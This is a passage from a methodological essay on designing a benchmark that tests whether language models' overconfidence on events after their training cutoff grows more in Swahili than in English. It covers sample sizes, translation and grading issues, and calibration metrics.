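| Swahili: overconfidence gap | 12 points | 35 points | +23 |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the extra rise in the overconfidence gap in the second language:

interaction = (35 − 12) − (15 − 3) = 11 points

A test that used only recent questions would show Swahili 20 points worse than English. The gap is already 9 points on questions from before the cutoff, so only 11 points are related to the date.

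The subtraction removes any problem that widens the Swahili gap by the same amount in both periods, such as clumsy translations or an unfamiliar answer format. Romanou and colleagues used a similar subtraction to study accuracy. They measured how often a model answered correctly in English but not in the original language. For questions about particular regions, this share ranged from 9% to 58% across models. After they subtracted the corresponding share for questions that don't depend on region, at most 6 percentage points remained, so most of what looked like a problem with regional knowledge was a general difficulty with the language.

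The same interaction can come from differences in confidence or in accuracy. In the table, accuracy falls by 25 points in both languages, so the whole interaction comes from confidence, which falls by 13 points in English but barely changes in Swahili. Suppose instead that Swahili confidence had also fallen by 13 points, to 64%, and Swahili accuracy by 36 points, to 29%. The interaction would again be 11 points, but it would come entirely from accuracy. A report of the test therefore needs to give the confidence and accuracy in each cell as well as the gap.

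The model must also start with accuracy well above chance in Swahili. On questions with four options, a model that is right 30% of the time before the cutoff can drop only about 5 points before it is guessing, while in English it might drop 25. Its Swahili gap could then rise less than its English gap because its Swahili accuracy had less room to fall. The seven models in Grimbly's main results averaged 35% on African exam questions, so this test would need stronger models or easier questions.

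Recurring events are a good source of questions. A league has a champion every season and a statistics office publishes inflation every month, so researchers can ask the same question about 2023 and 2026. Questions about facts that have changed, such as who the finance minister is, need a separate set. If a test mixed the two kinds and had more changed facts among its later Swahili questions, the mixture alone could produce an interaction between language and date.

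The effective cutoff may be earlier in Swahili than in English because few Swahili pages cover the last months before training ended. If the "before" questions run up to the English cutoff, some of the Swahili ones will concern events that the training data hardly covers in Swahili. This would probably widen the Swahili gap before the cutoff and make the interaction look too small. Leaving out questions from the months around the stated cutoff reduces both this problem and leaks of later information.

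### How many questions the test needs

For each answer, a researcher subtracts the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the confidence. The average of these differences in a cell is its overconfidence gap. If about half the answers are right and confidence varies little, each difference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error of the average over n questions is 0.5/√n. The interaction combines four such averages. If the cells are independent, their variances add up:

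variance of the interaction = 4 × 0.25 / n = 1/n

95% margin of error = 1.96 / √n

| Questions per cell | Questions in total | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 6.2 |
| 4,300 | 17,200 | 3.0 |

With 500 questions per cell, a measured interaction of 11 points would have a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. That interval excludes zero, but the true effect could be negligible or large. A test of this size would also fail to detect a true interaction of 11 points about three times in ten. Reducing that to two in ten takes about 650 questions per cell.

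Asking the same questions in both languages helps, because a question that is hard in English is often hard in Swahili too, and some of the chance variation cancels. If the correlation between the two languages' differences is ρ, the margin becomes

1.96 × √((1 − ρ) / n)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the margin with 500 questions per cell from 8.8 points to 6.2, and reduces the number of questions per cell needed for a 3-point margin from about 4,300 to about 2,100. The correlation may well be lower, because translation changes the difficulty of questions so much.

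Asking several questions about the same event widens the margin of error. Suppose a test has five questions on each election and the differences for any two of them correlate at 0.2. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Five hundred questions therefore give about as much information as 280 independent ones, and the margin for independent cells grows to 11.8 points. A test with 100 questions on 100 events can be more informative than one with 200 questions on 10 events.

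Running every question three times, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, shows how stable a model's answers are, but it doesn't replace adding new questions. They had only 50 questions of each type, so the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near one half is plus or minus 14 percentage points.

Few low-resource languages have enough questions for such a test. AfriMMLU has 500 per language, and Kale's Marathi study had only 201 local questions. Questions about later events may also stop working as a test once future models train on them. Keeping the questions private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, delays this but makes it harder for others to find mistakes in them.

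### Translations, native questions and difficulty

If all the questions come from English sources, the test may not cover the subjects Swahili speakers ask about. A better test would follow MultiLoKo by drawing one set of questions from English-language sources and another from Swahili sources, then asking every question in both languages. With 500 questions per set for each of the two periods, researchers would need 2,000 questions and collect 4,000 answers from each model.

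Local questions also have to name the country. Swahili speakers in Kenya and Tanzania live under different laws and governments, so "Who is the finance minister?" has more than one right answer. Asking in the local language can also help more for some countries than for others that share the language. Romanou and colleagues found that asking local questions in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay.

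*mmPISA-bench* is a useful example of a benchmark with checked translations. It contains 25 questions in 43 languages from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. PISA's organisers review whether each question can be translated before translators begin, then check the versions against one another. The benchmark compares these official translations with versions from Google Translate. Averaged over languages and reasoning settings, Claude models answered 92.3% of the official versions and 92.8% of the machine versions correctly. GPT-5.1 answered 89.5% and 90.1% correctly.

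This is encouraging for machine translation, but it doesn't justify using machine-translated Swahili questions without checking them. Swahili isn't among the 43 languages, and the questions were easy enough that the strongest settings got about 96% of them right. There were also only 25 questions, so a single question that a model always gets wrong lowers its accuracy in that language by 4 points. School questions about reading and mathematics also contain few new names.

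New names matter because the interaction between language and date cancels only translation errors that affect both periods equally. A reform passed last month may not yet have an agreed Swahili name, and two translators may choose different ones. Such errors would fall mostly in the later Swahili questions, where they would look like an interaction. Swahili speakers therefore need to check those questions with particular care, ideally against Swahili news reports.

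Human scores are a common measure of difficulty, but the same questions aren't always hard for models. The two rankings agree on the PISA questions, where Claude's accuracy was 99% on the lower and middle difficulty levels and 80% on the top ones. Mosolova and Seddah found a different pattern when they gave five French speakers quiz questions on the six topics that were hardest for models. The people's scores fell from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. The sample of people was small, and the choice of topics guaranteed low scores for the models, but a beginner question about French cheeses was clearly not easy for the models.

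People are more useful for showing that a question is fair. If Swahili speakers with web access can answer the earlier questions but not the later ones, the later questions may be ambiguous or have no reliable source. Swahili speakers might need longer than the minute per question that ConfidenceBench gave its human tester, because fewer pages cover the subject.

Researchers can use a newer model to check whether the later questions are harder. If its training data cover every period and its accuracy within each language is similar across periods, a sharp fall in the older model's accuracy is more likely to come from its training cutoff. Matching questions by difficulty score separately within each language would guard against remaining differences between English and Swahili.

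### Grading and measuring the answers

Every question should come with the source of its answer, the date on which that answer was correct, and, if the fact has changed, the earlier answers and their dates. Graders can then tell an outdated answer from an invented one. The prompt should give today's date in the same position in both languages, since moving the date from the system prompt to the question can change a model's answer.

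Native speakers should grade the answers without seeing the model's confidence. Automatic matching can reject a correct answer because of its spelling or because the model gave an English name in a Swahili sentence. In the invented example, rejecting one in twenty right answers in both Swahili cells would lower accuracy by 3.3 points before the cutoff and 2 points after it, so the interaction would change by 1.3 points. If graders wrongly rejected one in ten right answers only in the Swahili cell after the cutoff, because they didn't recognise new names, the interaction would grow by 4 points.

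The test also needs a fixed rule for refusals. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This avoids rewarding models for refusing hard questions, but a random answer to a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so refusals on these questions count as well calibrated. A model that often refuses recent questions in Swahili would seem better calibrated on them than it is. Reporting the share of refusals for each combination of language and date would reveal this.

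The overconfidence gap is a good measure for testing the interaction because it is signed. ECE is also useful, but it is biased upwards in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 4 percentage points by chance with 500 questions, and about 1.5 with 4,300. All four cells should therefore have the same number of questions and use the same bins.

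AUROC needs a large sample too. With 200 right answers and 300 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.05, and a comparison across four such cells has a margin of about 0.10. A small drop in AUROC for Swahili would go unnoticed.

Coverage at a fixed error rate comes closest to what users experience, but it is hard to measure using stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a sentiment test and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. No threshold can accept some of those answers and defer the rest, so a small difference in their error rate could move coverage from under half of the questions to more than half. In that study, the ranking of confidence methods depended on how the curve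 was filled in between such jumps. Researchers should report the coverage that real thresholds achieve and also use token probability or self-consistency where they can.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Explanation it would support | What it would leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The gap rises equally in both languages | Language and date are separate problems whose effects add up | Why Swahili was worse before the cutoff, and whether there is an interaction smaller than the margin |
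| The gap rises more in Swahili because confidence stays high | The model doesn't adjust its confidence for later events as well in Swahili | Whether it lacks the necessary information or fails to express it |
| The gap rises more in Swahili because accuracy falls further | The model has less background knowledge to guess from, or the later questions are harder | Which of the two is responsible |
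| The extra rise disappears on English questions of matching difficulty | Harder questions explain the extra rise | Why the questions are harder in Swahili |
| The gap rises more on subjects from Swahili sources, in both languages | Missing local knowledge matters more than the language of the question | Whether equally obscure English subjects would show the same rise |
| The gap rises less in Swahili | Possibly none, if accuracy was already near chance | Whether a more accurate model would show the same pattern |

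If confidence in Swahili stays high after the cutoff, comparing token probability with stated confidence would narrow down the cause. If token probability falls in both languages but stated confidence falls only in English, the Swahili token probabilities would contain a warning that the model's stated confidence omits. If neither signal falls in Swahili, researchers could train a probe on the hidden states to see whether they contain information about the risk of error. A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because a different probe might still find that information.

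Matching difficulty is especially important when the model does worse in Swahili before the cutoff. In the invented example, Swahili accuracy starts at 65% and English accuracy at 80%. A researcher could choose harder English questions, on which the model also starts at 65%, and later English questions that are equally hard. If the English gap on these questions also rises by 23 points, difficulty is enough to explain the extra rise in Swahili. If it rises by only 12 points, difficulty as measured by these scores can't explain the difference.

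If overconfidence rose equally in both languages, a developer could recalibrate by using English questions to estimate how much to lower confidence for each year since the cutoff, then adding a correction for Swahili fitted on older questions. But with 500 independent questions per cell, a measured interaction of zero would still be compatible with a true interaction of almost 9 points in either direction. The developer would need a larger test, or a safety margin of that size, before relying on the English estimate.
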